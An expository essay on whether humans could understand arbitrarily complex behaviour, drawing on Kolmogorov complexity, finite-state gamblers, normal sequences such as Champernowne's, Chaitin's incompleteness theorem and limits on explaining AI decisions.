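# Can humans understand arbitrarily complex behaviour? Finite memory, algorithmic randomness and the limits of comprehension

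## The question and the concepts it needs

Philosophers have long asked whether human understanding has limits, and since the 1930s theoretical computer science has supplied terms exact enough to settle parts of the question. One version of it is whether an animal, a machine or an alien civilisation could behave in ways that no human would ever make sense of, however long people studied them. Such behaviour might be fully observable and follow rules throughout, yet still seem random to every human observer.

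The simplest argument for a limit on what humans can understand is that human memory is finite, so some patterns have no description short enough to fit into it. A person who meets one of these patterns cannot hold the rule behind it, so on this argument the pattern must look like noise to them. Even a genius with twice the memory would face the same limit at a somewhat higher level of complexity.

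The reply is that anyone who can follow simple instructions can carry out by hand any program that any computer can run, using pencil and paper to record whatever they can't remember. If an alien mind works by rules, a patient person could work through the same rules line by line. On this view, other minds may be faster or better informed than ours, but none has thoughts that we couldn't in principle understand.

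The science-fiction writer Greg Egan holds the second view. He told the philosopher Russell Blackford in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) that humans could understand whatever billion-year-old aliens had to say, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook". The physicist David Deutsch agrees in *The Beginning of Infinity*, arguing that computers can make up for any lack of speed or memory. Others disagree. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complex Novelty* (2008), thinks that some insights require a large enough and suitably designed brain. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that a mind with finitely many states can never fully understand minds with many more. The physicist David Wolpert, in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), suspects that human science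 and mathematics, which are built from finite strings of symbols, may capture only a small part of reality. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes an intermediate position. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he accepts that we could follow a much faster mind only "in extreme slow motion", which is a limit of time and resources, not of principle.

### Behaviour and observer

Behaviour here means everything an observer can record of what a system does, written as a string of symbols. The symbols are usually bits (zeros and ones), because any finite record can be translated into them. A compact disc stores each channel of sound as 44,100 measurements a second, each 16 bits long. One channel therefore takes 705,600 bits a second, and a million bits hold less than a second and a half of it. The definition leaves out what happens inside the system, so two machines that are built very differently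 but leave the same record have the same behaviour, and someone can have the record without having the program that produced it.

An observer is any person or system that reads the behaviour, with a stated amount of memory and time. The definition includes these amounts because the two sides tend to have different observers in mind. The argument from memory concerns a brain with no external aids, whereas Egan's student of the aliens also has an unlimited notebook and unlimited time. The first observer could fail where the second succeeds, in which case both sides are right about the observer they had in mind.

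The question must specify how much time a person has, as well as how much memory. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson compares writing down a thousand-digit number with counting up to it. Writing it takes a few minutes, but counting to it would take longer than the stars will last, even though each step is as easy as the one before and the running total never exceeds a thousand digits. He concludes that quantitative gaps this large should count as qualitative ones.

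The strictest model of finite memory is the finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input once, symbol by symbol. A machine with ten bits of memory has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Its current state is its only record of the string it has read so far.

Specifying observers this way allows a precise definition of noise. A string is noise to an observer if no test within that observer's memory and time can distinguish it from fair coin flips. Whether a string is noise therefore depends on the observer, so the same recording can be noise to a child and a readable message to a cryptographer who has the key.

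### Machines that can run any program

Alan Turing described the standard mathematical model of a computer in 1936, basing it on a clerk doing sums on paper. A Turing machine has a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol or a blank. At every step the machine reads the symbol on one square, looks up the rule for that symbol and its current state, writes a symbol, moves one square left or right, and enters its next state or stops. Two rules are enough to add one to a binary number, starting from its right-hand end. If the machine reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to a 1, leaving 1100 (twelve).

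Turing also showed that a single machine can run any program, given enough time and storage. This universal machine reads another machine's rules and input from its tape and imitates that machine step by step. Mathematicians have built universal machines with only a few dozen rules. The notebook reply is strong because a person imitating one of these has to remember only a short table of rules, the current state and the current square. Everything else, including the alien program, stays on paper.

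The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by following a definite procedure. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "definite procedure" is an informal idea, and nobody can prove it equal to a formal one. The evidence for it is that every serious attempt to make the idea precise has picked out the same class of calculations. Church's attempt, the first, looked nothing like a machine with a tape. Logicians have also defined imaginary machines that can calculate more than Turing's, for example by consulting an "oracle" that answers questions no program can answer. Wolpert and Yampolskiy both use such machines in their arguments, though nobody has built one or knows how to.

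The thesis sets no limit on time or tape. With a limited tape, a Turing machine becomes a finite-state machine, though possibly an enormous one, and every physical brain and computer is limited in this way. The thesis also concerns only calculation, and doesn't settle whether calculating something amounts to understanding it. Yampolskiy grants that people and superintelligent machines belong to the same class in theory, "given infinite time", but claims that in practice they do not.

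### Kolmogorov complexity

The argument from memory concerns patterns that need a long description. Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, measures how long that description must be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Strings of the same length can have very different complexities, as three examples of a million bits each show.

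The first consists of a million zeros. The Python instruction `print('0'*10**6)` produces it and has sixteen characters, or 128 bits at eight bits a character. K is therefore tiny, and it stays tiny for a billion or a trillion zeros.

The second consists of the first million binary digits of pi, which begin 11.001001000011111101101010. They have no visible order, and zeros and ones appear about equally often, though nobody has proved that this continues forever. Yet a short program can print them. It can use John Machin's 1706 formula, π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239), where arctan(x) is the endless sum x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 and so on. Each term of the slower sum, arctan(1/5), adds between four and five binary digits of precision, so about 215,000 terms give the million. The whole program takes a few hundred characters, so K is at most a few thousand bits, well under one per cent of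 the string's length.

The third string records a million flips of a fair coin. Its shortest program almost certainly contains the string itself and an instruction to print it, so K is about a million. Such a string is incompressible, meaning that it has no description much shorter than itself, and mathematicians call a finite string with this property algorithmically random. Exceptions are possible, since the coin could land the same way every time. But there are so few short programs that fewer than one in a million strings of this length have a description that saves more than twenty bits.

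K is a property of the string, whatever produced it. If a machine with some purpose emitted the same sequence as the coin, the two records would have the same K. An observer who knows that a record is incompressible therefore knows that there is no shorter way to write it down, but not whether anything produced it on purpose.

The choice of programming language affects K by a limited amount. Suppose one person measures K in Python and another uses a different language. Either can take the other's shortest program and put in front of it an interpreter, a program that runs the other language. The two values of K therefore differ by no more than the length of an interpreter, which is the same for every string. This difference hardly matters for a behaviour of billions of bits, but it can dominate the result for a short one, because a language could have a one-letter command for any particular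 string.

K also depends only on the length of the shortest program and, as Aaronson points out, not on the time, memory or any other resources the program uses. This matters to an observer with a small memory. The text of the pi program fits on an index card, but a person running it as described needs scratch paper for numbers a million bits long. A short description may thus be easy to remember but exhausting to use. It may also be hard to find. A short program for a string proves that K is small, but no general procedure computes K for every string, so a record that has resisted all attempts at compression may still have a short rule that everybody missed.

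### Detecting, predicting and explaining

Someone on a train overhears two passengers talking in a language she has never heard before. She knows within seconds that it is speech, because the sounds come in bursts, some recur, and the voices take turns. She has detected a pattern, but she can't predict the next word or say what a single sentence means.

Detecting, predicting and explaining a behaviour are separate achievements. Detecting it means telling it from noise, predicting it means forecasting its next symbols, and explaining it means having a model of why it happens as it does. With enough recordings, the woman on the train could improve her predictions by counting which sounds tend to follow which, without getting any closer to an explanation. Fluent speakers can explain nearly every sentence they hear, but they usually could not have predicted it.

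People searching for alien signals would start where she does. Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar exploration, describes the method while discussing a story by the novelist Stephen Baxter, in which astronomers have six years of data from an alien transmission. They calculate how likely one element is to follow another, then how likely it is to follow a given pair, and so on for longer sequences. From these statistics they are certain that the signal is far more than noise, but they still cannot read it. Baxter's signal is fictional, but people use the same statistics on human languages.

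An observer who can predict a string better than chance can also detect that it isn't random. Suppose an observer guesses each bit of a million-bit string from the bits before it and gets 51 per cent right. If the bits were coin flips, any observer would get about 500,000 right, with a standard deviation of 500. A score of 510,000 is twenty standard deviations above that, which shows beyond reasonable doubt that the string is not a run of coin flips. No similar argument shows that an observer who can predict a string can also explain it.

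Explaining is also the hardest of the three to define, because people disagree about how much an explanation has to include. Yampolskiy sets the standard very high. By "incomprehensibility" he means that no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions, which he distinguishes from being unable to predict them. His example is a program that approves loans by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that gives only the two weightiest facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, since the other 98 also counted. Listing all hundred with their weights would be accurate, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. Most people would accept something in between from a bank manager and say they had understood the decision.

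Much of the dispute over incomprehensible minds comes from confusing the three. The argument from memory starts with a description too long to hold, which bears on complete explanation, and ends with behaviour that looks like noise, which is a claim about detection. The woman on the train has no description of the language, yet it does not sound like noise to her. The notebook reply equates prediction with understanding, since a person who runs an alien's program by hand will only produce the alien's next symbols, perhaps after a very long time. It also assumes that the person has the program, whereas an observer starts with nothing but the record.

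## What follows when a description is too long to remember

The argument from memory starts from the true premise that for any finite memory, some strings have no description short enough to fit in it. Counting is enough to prove this, and also to prove the stronger result that almost all strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

### Why almost all strings are incompressible

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, since each position can hold a 0 or a 1. A program is also a string of bits, and one that shortens an n-bit string by more than 10 bits is at most n − 11 bits long. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 possible programs with lengths from zero to n − 11. Each program prints at most one string before it stops, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ of the 2ⁿ strings, or fewer than 1 in 1,024, can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

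The true share is even smaller, because some short programs never stop, some print strings of a different length, and some print the same string as another program (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). Knowing more doesn't make a run of coin flips easier to compress. Even if every program could consult a library of any size, with contents that don't depend on the string, there would be no more short programs than before. Each would still print at most one string, so the same limit of 1 in 1,024 would apply.

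Incompressible strings are also noise, in the sense that they pass every statistical test for randomness. The logician Per Martin-Löf defined such tests in general terms in 1965 and proved this result, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts. Incompressible strings pass because a string that fails a test is unusual, and an unusual string has a shorter description. Suppose that no more than a third of the bits in a million-bit string are zeros. Few strings are so unbalanced, and a short program can list them all in order, so the string can be described by its position in the list. Writing down that position takes about 918,000 bits, which saves more than 80,000. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) uses the same example, along with palindromes, which need only half their length because the second half repeats the first backwards.

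An observer who could predict a string could also describe it more briefly. If they guessed 51 per cent of a million bits correctly, they could describe the string by recording where the guesses were wrong, saving about 290 bits. Any guessing method chosen in advance would do this well on very few strings.

An incompressible string is noise to everyone except an observer who already has a copy, such as the person who flipped the coin and wrote down the results. A mind with a larger memory can store more of the string, but storing it doesn't reveal a pattern. If aliens broadcast nothing but coin flips, no listener, human or otherwise, will find anything in the signal. The great majority of strings are incompressible, so the failure to understand them isn't a specifically human limit.

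### The band between memory and length

The disputed cases are strings that have a shorter description, but one too long for a particular observer to remember. Let m be the observer's memory in bits and n the length of the string x. If K(x) is below m, the shortest description fits into memory, though it may be hard to find or slow to run. If K(x) is close to n, the string is noise to every observer. In the disputed cases, K(x) is larger than m but well below n. Such a string has a pattern, and a mind with enough memory could hold its full description.

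Estimates of human memory in bits vary widely, so the examples below use an imaginary observer with a memory of a billion (10⁹) bits. A record of 10¹⁵ bits whose shortest description is 10¹² bits is in the band, because the description is much shorter than the record but still a thousand times larger than the observer's memory. Such a string can be constructed for any memory size m by adding any number of zeros to an incompressible string longer than m.

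Strings in the band are extremely rare, but their rarity doesn't refute the argument from memory. By the same counting argument, fewer than one n-bit string in 2 to the power n/2 has a description of less than half its length, so a long run of coin flips will almost never produce such a string. But records of how animals, machines and civilisations behave are, unlike coin flips, full of repetition and regularity, and every string with much regularity is among the rare ones.

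### The pigeonhole argument

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) argues that there are minds that no human can ever fully understand, "as can be demonstrated by the pigeonhole principle". This principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. He treats every mind as a program, which can be written as a whole number. There are infinitely many such programs, and some have far more possible states than a human mind, which has only finitely many.

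The natural way to fill in the steps is with the pigeonhole principle. Suppose that to fully understand another mind, a human needs a separate state of their own for each of its states. If the other mind has more states than the human, at least two of its states must correspond to the same human state, and the human can't tell those two apart.

People rarely understand anything in this way, because a rule can cover far more cases than anyone could list. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to pair one 64-bit number with another, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that wrote out a trillion sums a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to finish the table. A child who can add in columns doesn't need the table. In binary, each column contains two digits and perhaps a carry, so the child can work out every sum in the table from just eight cases, remembering only the carry when moving to the next column.

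A machine that adds 64-bit numbers has fewer states than a brain, since 128 bits is very little memory. But a binary counter with more digits than a brain has bits would have more states than the brain. Yampolskiy's argument implies that no human could fully understand such a counter, yet the two rules given earlier for adding one to a binary number describe every step it will take. A person who couldn't memorise the whole display could still start at the right-hand end and work out what each digit would be after the next step.

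The argument therefore confuses knowing a system's rule with knowing its current state. Keeping track of the state takes enough memory to hold all of it, but the rule may be very short. Yampolskiy writes in the same paper that one mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. A person who knows the counter's two rules and can see its display can do this, so by his definition they understand the counter's function.

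Counting rules instead of states repairs the argument. An observer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states, so it can hold at most 2ᵐ different rules. Infinitely many rules lead to different behaviour, so some are too long for this observer. This version is sound, and it shows that there could be minds whose complete rule no human could hold. But we can't tell from a mind's number of states whether it is one of them.

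In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proves a related limit that applies even to predictors with unlimited time and storage. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, he constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the program's prediction, so the program is always wrong. This sequence is hardly more complex than the program, because it can be described by the program plus an instruction to reverse each prediction. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more.

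Legg's theorem supports the idea that a more capable mind needs a longer description, but it concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. It doesn't rule out a simple predictor learning a particular sequence far more complex than itself. The theorem applies to alien minds as well as human ones, since for each mind there is a sequence it always fails to predict.

### Exact explanations

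In his later paper, Yampolskiy applies the counting argument to explanations. He encodes an AI's decision, together with the data and model behind it, as a whole number. Since some whole numbers are incompressible, he infers that some decisions have no explanation that is both exact and simpler than the full model. The counting argument shows that incompressible numbers exist, but not that they include the numbers that encode an actual system's decisions. The process that produces those decisions may be very regular. For example, a table of 2¹²⁸ sums is far too long to remember, but the short rule for addition generates every entry.

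*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) presents the general result that an explanation simpler than the model it explains must be wrong somewhere. If "simpler" means lower Kolmogorov complexity, this follows almost directly from the definition. An explanation that was always right would be a program for the model's behaviour, so it couldn't be shorter than the shortest such program. That program may still be much shorter than the model as stored. The result holds even for a system as simple as a thermostat, so it doesn't identify a point at which minds become too complex for humans to understand.

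Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the AI's task. They measure difficulty by the average length of the shortest program that produces the right answer when given the question. They measure the AI's performance by perplexity, which is low when the AI gives high probability to the answers that occur. An explanation counts as completely faithful only if a fixed program can use it to calculate the AI's output probabilities to any desired precision.

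They prove that the length of a completely faithful explanation plus the average logarithm of the perplexity can't be much less than the average complexity of an answer. With a faithful explanation, one can calculate the probability the AI assigns to each answer, and then compress the answers by giving probable ones short codes. The explanation and the code together describe the right answer, so they can't be shorter than its shortest description. If the AI performs well, the codes are short, so the explanation has to be long when the answers are complex.

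This result is more rigorous than Yampolskiy's, but it requires long explanations only when individual answers are long. An answer can always serve as its own description, so its complexity can't be much greater than its length. For answers of 50,000 bits, about a thousand words of plain text, the theorem could at most rule out explanations shorter than roughly a thousand words. It could rule out every explanation shorter than an encyclopedia only if typical answers were that long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should stop expecting complete faithfulness and instead explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use.

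### Patterns that are too long to store but easy to notice

Behaviour may not look like noise even when its complete description is too long to remember. For example, suppose a record contains a trillion zeros followed by a trillion coin flips. Its shortest description is about a trillion bits long, a thousand times more than the imaginary observer can hold. Yet the observer will notice a pattern almost at once, because counting to fifty takes only six bits of memory and a fair coin would produce fifty zeros in a row at the start only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

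The observer can also predict the first half of this record perfectly after a few symbols. Nobody can predict the second half better than chance, even with enough memory to store all of it. The extra memory lets a larger mind store the coin flips without understanding them any better. Legg uses the reverse arrangement, a random string followed by endless zeros. A program that always predicts zero is right every time once the zeros begin, however complex the random string was.

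A repeating string avoids the possible objection that these strings simply join something trivial to something impossible. Suppose a machine produces a block of 10¹² random bits and then repeats it for ever. A record of a thousand repetitions is 10¹⁵ bits long, but its shortest description is little more than the block and an instruction to repeat it. This string, the example given above, is in the band because the observer can't store even one per cent of the block.

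The observer can still discover the repetition with very little memory:

1. Store the first 100 bits as a snippet.
2. Keep the most recent 100 bits of the record for comparison, and count each new symbol with a 40-bit counter, which can count to about 1.1 × 10¹².
3. When the snippet appears again, note the count and restart the counter.
4. Check whether the snippet returns after the same number of symbols.

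All of this takes fewer than 300 bits. A random 100-bit stretch has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of matching the snippet, so the chance of a false match anywhere in the block is less than one in a billion billion. When the snippet returns after exactly 10¹² symbols, and again after another 10¹², the observer can be practically certain that the record is not a series of coin flips.

This procedure depends on the block being random, because a snippet could occur many times within a more orderly block. Ergün, Jowhari and Sağlam devised a method that works for any exactly repeating block and reads the record only once. According to *Streaming Periodicity with Mismatches* (2017), its memory grows with the square of the logarithm of the record's length, as long as the block is at most half the record. For 10¹⁵ symbols, that square is only about 2,500. If the block is longer, the memory required grows in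 proportion to the record.

Real behaviour seldom repeats exactly, as *Streaming periodicity with mismatches, wildcards, and edits* (2025) notes. Methods for finding imperfect repetition need more memory as the number of mismatches increases. *Streaming Periodicity with Mismatches* describes a method whose memory use depends on the number of mismatches and the logarithm of the record's length. Finding a very long repeating block therefore takes little memory relative to its length if it contains only a few errors.

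To predict every symbol, however, the observer would have to store the entire block, because it is incompressible. An observer who has kept only the snippet can predict 100 symbols out of every 10¹² and must guess the rest. An observer who used the whole billion-bit memory to store part of the block could predict one symbol in a thousand perfectly, which would raise the overall success rate from 50 to about 50.05 per cent.

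A mind with a memory of several trillion bits could store the block and would make no errors after the first repetition. It would predict far better than the small observer, although both know that the record repeats every 10¹² symbols and neither can find any pattern within the block. When a description exceeds an observer's memory, complete prediction can therefore be impossible even though detecting the regularity is easy.

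### Why nobody can prove that a long string has no pattern

An observer can prove that a record has a pattern by finding a short program that prints it. One way to search is to run all possible programs side by side, adding longer ones as the search continues and noting the shortest that has printed the record so far. Proving that there is no pattern is harder. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that there is no general way to certify that the best program found is the shortest. A shorter one may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will ever stop.

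The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that this obstacle also limits mathematical proof. His theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which can express nearly all of modern mathematics. For each formal system that proves only true statements about K, there is a constant k such that the system can't prove K(x) > k for any string x, even though K(x) > k is true for all but finitely many strings.

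Bédard gives the proof, which resembles an old paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". That phrase has nineteen syllables, so it seems to describe a number that no phrase that short can describe. Chaitin's version replaces phrases with programs. It uses a program that goes through all the proofs in a formal system until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity greater than k, then prints that string and stops.

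This program contains the axioms and rules of the system, the number k, and a few instructions for the search. Writing down k takes few bits, since even a million needs only twenty, so for a large enough k the whole program is shorter than k bits. If the search succeeded, the program would print a string that no program of k bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the system contains no such proof.

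To illustrate the result, Bédard supposes that the constant for ZFC is 5,000 bits. Fewer than one 6,000-bit string in 2⁹⁹⁹ has a description of 5,000 bits or less. Someone who flips a coin 6,000 times can therefore be almost certain that the resulting string has a complexity above 5,000 bits, but ZFC can't prove that any specific string does. Adding axioms can increase the constant, but the new system will still have one.

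Chaitin's theorem makes the argument from memory hard to apply to any actual behaviour. A person who knows a dozen songs by heart remembers more than 5,000 bits. If Bédard's figure is roughly right, ZFC can't prove that any particular record has a shortest description too long for a human to remember, even though infinitely many strings have this property. Statistics can provide strong evidence that a record has it when the source is known to be a fair coin, as in Bédard's example, but the observer of an alien signal doesn't know its source.

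### Minds that grow from a short program

The argument so far has assumed that a mind too difficult for humans to understand would have a high Kolmogorov complexity. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt this. He imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe from simple laws, with no outside input and no true randomness. Over an immense time, life evolves there, develops science and builds a civilisation that spans the simulated universe. Since the program produces this entire history, the history has a complexity of about 400 bits, or fifty characters of text.

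Yudkowsky claims that no closed deterministic system can increase its Kolmogorov complexity. Describing the system's state at a particular moment also requires saying when to stop the program, but a number that picks out one nanosecond in a trillion years takes only 95 bits. In another of his examples, a program simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the most successful one. The winner may look far more intricate than its ancestors, but its complexity is no greater than the program's.

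Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of how difficult a mind is to follow. Almost anyone could memorise the 400-bit program, but doing so would not help them understand the civilisation. A long series of coin flips has about the highest complexity possible for its length, yet it contains nothing to understand. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about ability when he rejects the claim that a mind must gain complexity from outside to improve at mathematics: "Swallowing a bucket of random bits will increase your Kolmogorov complexity too." Likewise, although Legg's theorem shows that a powerful predictor has to be complex, filling a predictor with random data won't make it powerful.

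Yudkowsky also points out that a part can have a much higher complexity than the whole that contains it. A short program can print the digits of pi indefinitely. To print only a thousand digits from some remote position, one must also specify the position, and that number may itself have more than a thousand digits. Similarly, the 400-bit program describes the whole civilisation, but specifying one mind within it could take an enormous number of bits. Observers usually record only a part, such as the signals from one planet, so their record could have a high complexity even if the universe that produced it has a low one.

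Actual minds also receive information from their surroundings. If a deterministic mind began as a short program, an observer with a full record of its inputs would need only that program to reproduce its behaviour. The record might be far too long to remember, but then the description would be long because of the mind's experience, not the rules by which it thinks. Even with the program and every input, the observer would still have to carry out all the steps that produce the behaviour, and Kolmogorov complexity does not measure the number of steps.

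## Patterns that a fixed memory cannot exploit

Applying a rule short enough to memorise may still take more working memory than an observer has. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states, gives a precise model of this limit. Mathematicians have worked out which infinite sequences such a machine can exploit, and some of the sequences it can't exploit follow very simple rules. This result supports the argument from memory, but it barely applies to records short enough for anyone to read.

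### A gambler with a fixed number of states

In 1972 Claus-Peter Schnorr and Hermann Stimm modelled the observer as a gambler. A finite-state gambler starts with a capital of 1 and reads an endless sequence of bits. Before each bit, it divides all its capital between bets on 0 and 1. The winning bet doubles and the losing bet is lost. The division depends only on the gambler's current state, and each bit determines the next state.

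An even split leaves the capital unchanged, so it amounts to not betting. A gambler that puts 80 per cent on 1 has 1.6 times its capital if a 1 comes next and 0.4 times if a 0 does. Against a fair coin, no strategy has an expected profit, and the chance of ever multiplying the capital by 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the sequence didn't come from fair coin flips.

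The theorem concerns sequences that the mathematician Émile Borel called normal in 1909. In a normal sequence, half the bits are 0s and half are 1s, each of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 makes up a quarter of all pairs, each block of three makes up an eighth of all such blocks, and so on for every length. These proportions need to hold only in the limit, as the length of the sequence tends to infinity.

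*Asymptotic Divergences and Strong Dichotomy* (Huang, Lutz and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem of Schnorr and Stimm. If a sequence is not normal, some finite-state gambler's capital passes an exponentially growing target infinitely often. If the sequence is normal, every finite-state gambler that keeps betting loses its capital exponentially fast.

An example shows why the gambler wins in the first case. Suppose half the bits in a sequence are 1s, but when the sequence is cut into pairs, 00 and 11 each make up 40 per cent of the pairs, and 01 and 10 each make up 10 per cent. A gambler with three states can exploit this. In its starting state, it bets nothing and reads the first bit of a pair. It then moves to one of two other states, depending on that bit, and bets 80 per cent of its capital on seeing the same bit again and the other 20 per cent on seeing the opposite bit. Over 100 pairs,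 it is right about 80 times, which turns a capital of 1 into roughly 235 million. The same method works for longer blocks, but the gambler needs a state for every possible beginning of a block.

The second case depends on a result that Valerii Agafonov published in 1968. If a finite-state machine reading a normal sequence keeps returning to a certain state, half of the bits it reads in that state will be 1s. In a normal sequence, all blocks of a given length, say a million bits, are equally frequent, as they would be among coin flips. From any starting state, the bits the machine reads in the chosen state are a nearly even mixture of 0s and 1s in almost all of these blocks. Because there are only finitely many starting states, the blocks that are exceptions for at least one of them are still rare, and they become rarer as the blocks get longer.

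Betting unevenly in any such state must therefore lose money. A gambler that puts 60 per cent of its capital on 1 multiplies that capital by 1.2 on about half its visits to the state and by 0.8 on the other half, which leaves 0.96 of the capital after every two visits. After 1,000 visits, about a billionth remains. Huang and colleagues define the risk of a bet that puts a fraction b on 1 as −½ log₂(4b(1 − b)) bits, which is zero for an even split and 0.029 bits for a 60/40 one. They prove that on a normal sequence the capital shrinks roughly as 2 to the power of minus the total risk.

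More elaborate gamblers do no better. *The Agafonov and Schnorr-Stimm theorems for probabilistic automata* (2025) extends the theorem to machines that toss coins to choose their next state. *Conditional normality and finite-state dimensions revisited* (2024) considers a team of finite-state gamblers who split the starting capital and bet separately. The team's combined bet depends on how much each member has won so far, so no single finite-state machine can copy it, but the team still can't beat a sequence that defeats every individual gambler.

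### Compression gives the same answer

Dai, Lathrop and colleagues (2001) proved in *Finite-State Dimension* that an observer with a fixed memory finds no more pattern by compressing a sequence than by betting on it. They defined a number between 0 and 1 for every sequence, based on how well finite-state gamblers do against it, and showed that it equals the best compression ratio that finite-state machines can achieve without losing information. The number is 1 for a normal sequence, which no such machine can shorten by any fixed percentage, and 0 for one that repeats the same block for ever.

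If the pairs in the earlier example are otherwise independent, that sequence has a dimension of about 0.86, so a finite-state compressor can reduce it to about 86 per cent of its length. The remaining 14 per cent determines how fast the gambler's capital grows, which is by a factor of about 2 to the power 0.14 for each bit. According to Gu, Lutz and Moser in *Dimensions of Copeland-Erdös Sequences*, predicting the next bit and counting block frequencies lead to the same dimension. A finite-state observer who fails at one of these tasks on an endless sequence will therefore fail at the others.

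*A Markov-Chain Characterization of Finite-State Dimension and a Generalization of Agafonov's Theorem* (2025) extends Agafonov's result, in a weaker form, to nearly normal sequences, whose finite-state dimension is high enough but below 1. If a finite-state observer can find only a slight regularity in such a sequence, using a finite-state machine to select some of its bits won't reveal an obvious one.

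### Counting in binary

A sequence can be normal and still have a very short description. In 1933 the mathematician David Champernowne wrote the positive integers one after another, as 123456789101112…, and proved that the resulting sequence of decimal digits is normal. Gu and colleagues note that his argument works in every base. In binary the integers are 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110, 111, 1000 and so on, and the sequence begins 110111001011101111000. One line of Python prints it as far as the integers below a billion:

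`print(''.join(f'{i:b}' for i in range(1,10**9)))`

This program has 48 characters, or 384 bits. But by the theorem of Schnorr and Stimm, no finite-state machine, however large, can profit in the limit by betting on the program's endless output.

This is because, among integers with the same number of binary digits, the digits after the leading 1 run through every possible combination exactly once, so short blocks occur about equally often. Only the leading 1s and the joins between integers disturb this balance, and their share of the sequence shrinks as the integers get longer.

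Champernowne's sequence is one of many normal sequences made by writing integers one after another. Champernowne conjectured that the primes also form one, and Arthur Copeland and Paul Erdős proved this in 1946 for the primes and any other list that includes enough of the integers. Gu and colleagues extended the result to sparser lists. If a list contains about √n of the first n integers, for example, no finite-state machine can compress the resulting sequence to less than half its length.

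A person with a notebook can predict every digit of Champernowne's sequence by writing down the current integer and adding one. A finite-state machine can do the same as long as the current integer fits in its memory. Since there are twice as many integers with 31 binary digits as with 30, one more digit of storage roughly doubles how far the machine can follow the sequence. But the integers eventually outgrow any fixed memory, and the theorem is about the digits after that point.

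For the imaginary observer with a billion bits of memory, that point is extremely far away. In a record of 10¹⁵ bits, the integers reach only 45 binary digits, so the observer could predict the whole record using a tiny part of its memory. The integers would outgrow a billion bits only when the record's length in bits was a number with about 300 million decimal digits.

An observer with too little memory to hold the current integer can still see that the sequence isn't random. Among integers with exactly L binary digits, the first digit is always 1 and half of the others are 1s, so the share of 1s is 1/2 + 1/(2L). At L = 30 this is 51.7 per cent. The 30-digit integers together contain about 16 billion digits, and in that many fair coin flips, an equal excess of heads would be more than 4,000 standard deviations above the average. The observer can detect the excess with two counters, one for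 the digits and one for the 1s, which together need fewer than 70 bits of memory.

A gambler with a single state, and therefore no memory, could also exploit this excess. If it always put 51.7 per cent of its capital on 1, the 30-digit integers alone would multiply its capital by a number with nearly four million digits. It would start losing only when the integers reached about 60 digits and the excess of 1s became too small for its bets. A machine reading a billion digits a second would need about 2,000 years to reach that point. After that the gambler would lose everything, as the theorem implies.

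The 30-digit integers have an even plainer pattern. Adding one to a binary number changes only about two digits on average, so each digit matches the one 30 places earlier about 93 per cent of the time. A machine that stores the last 30 digits can use this to guess the next one.

Normality does not restrict what a finite record looks like, because a normal sequence stays normal when a trillion zeros are added to the front. Champernowne's sequence shows that a fixed memory can fail to exploit a very simple rule, but it does not show that a record of realistic length will look random. Other short rules, designed to fool observers with limited resources, produce sequences that look much more random.

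### A sequence to defeat any predictor

A memory that grows with the record is enough to predict Champernowne's sequence, but not every sequence. Legg uses a diagonal argument to build a sequence that defeats even a predictor with unlimited time and storage, by making each term the opposite of what that predictor guesses.

Suppose the predictor always guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. It first guesses 0, so the sequence begins with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. The two symbols are now tied, so the same steps repeat and produce 101010…, a pattern people can easily continue.

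A sequence that defeats one predictor may therefore be easy for another. Legg shows that every sequence a program can generate has a predictor only slightly more complex than the sequence itself, since the predictor can run the generating program. Guessing at random doesn't help the first predictor do better than chance, because the sequence can always continue with the symbol that predictor is less likely to guess.

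Generating this sequence for a superhuman predictor that a program could simulate means running the predictor before every bit. An adversary with a copy of someone's mind might do this, but an alien civilisation that wasn't trying to defeat its observers would have no reason to produce the one sequence that does.

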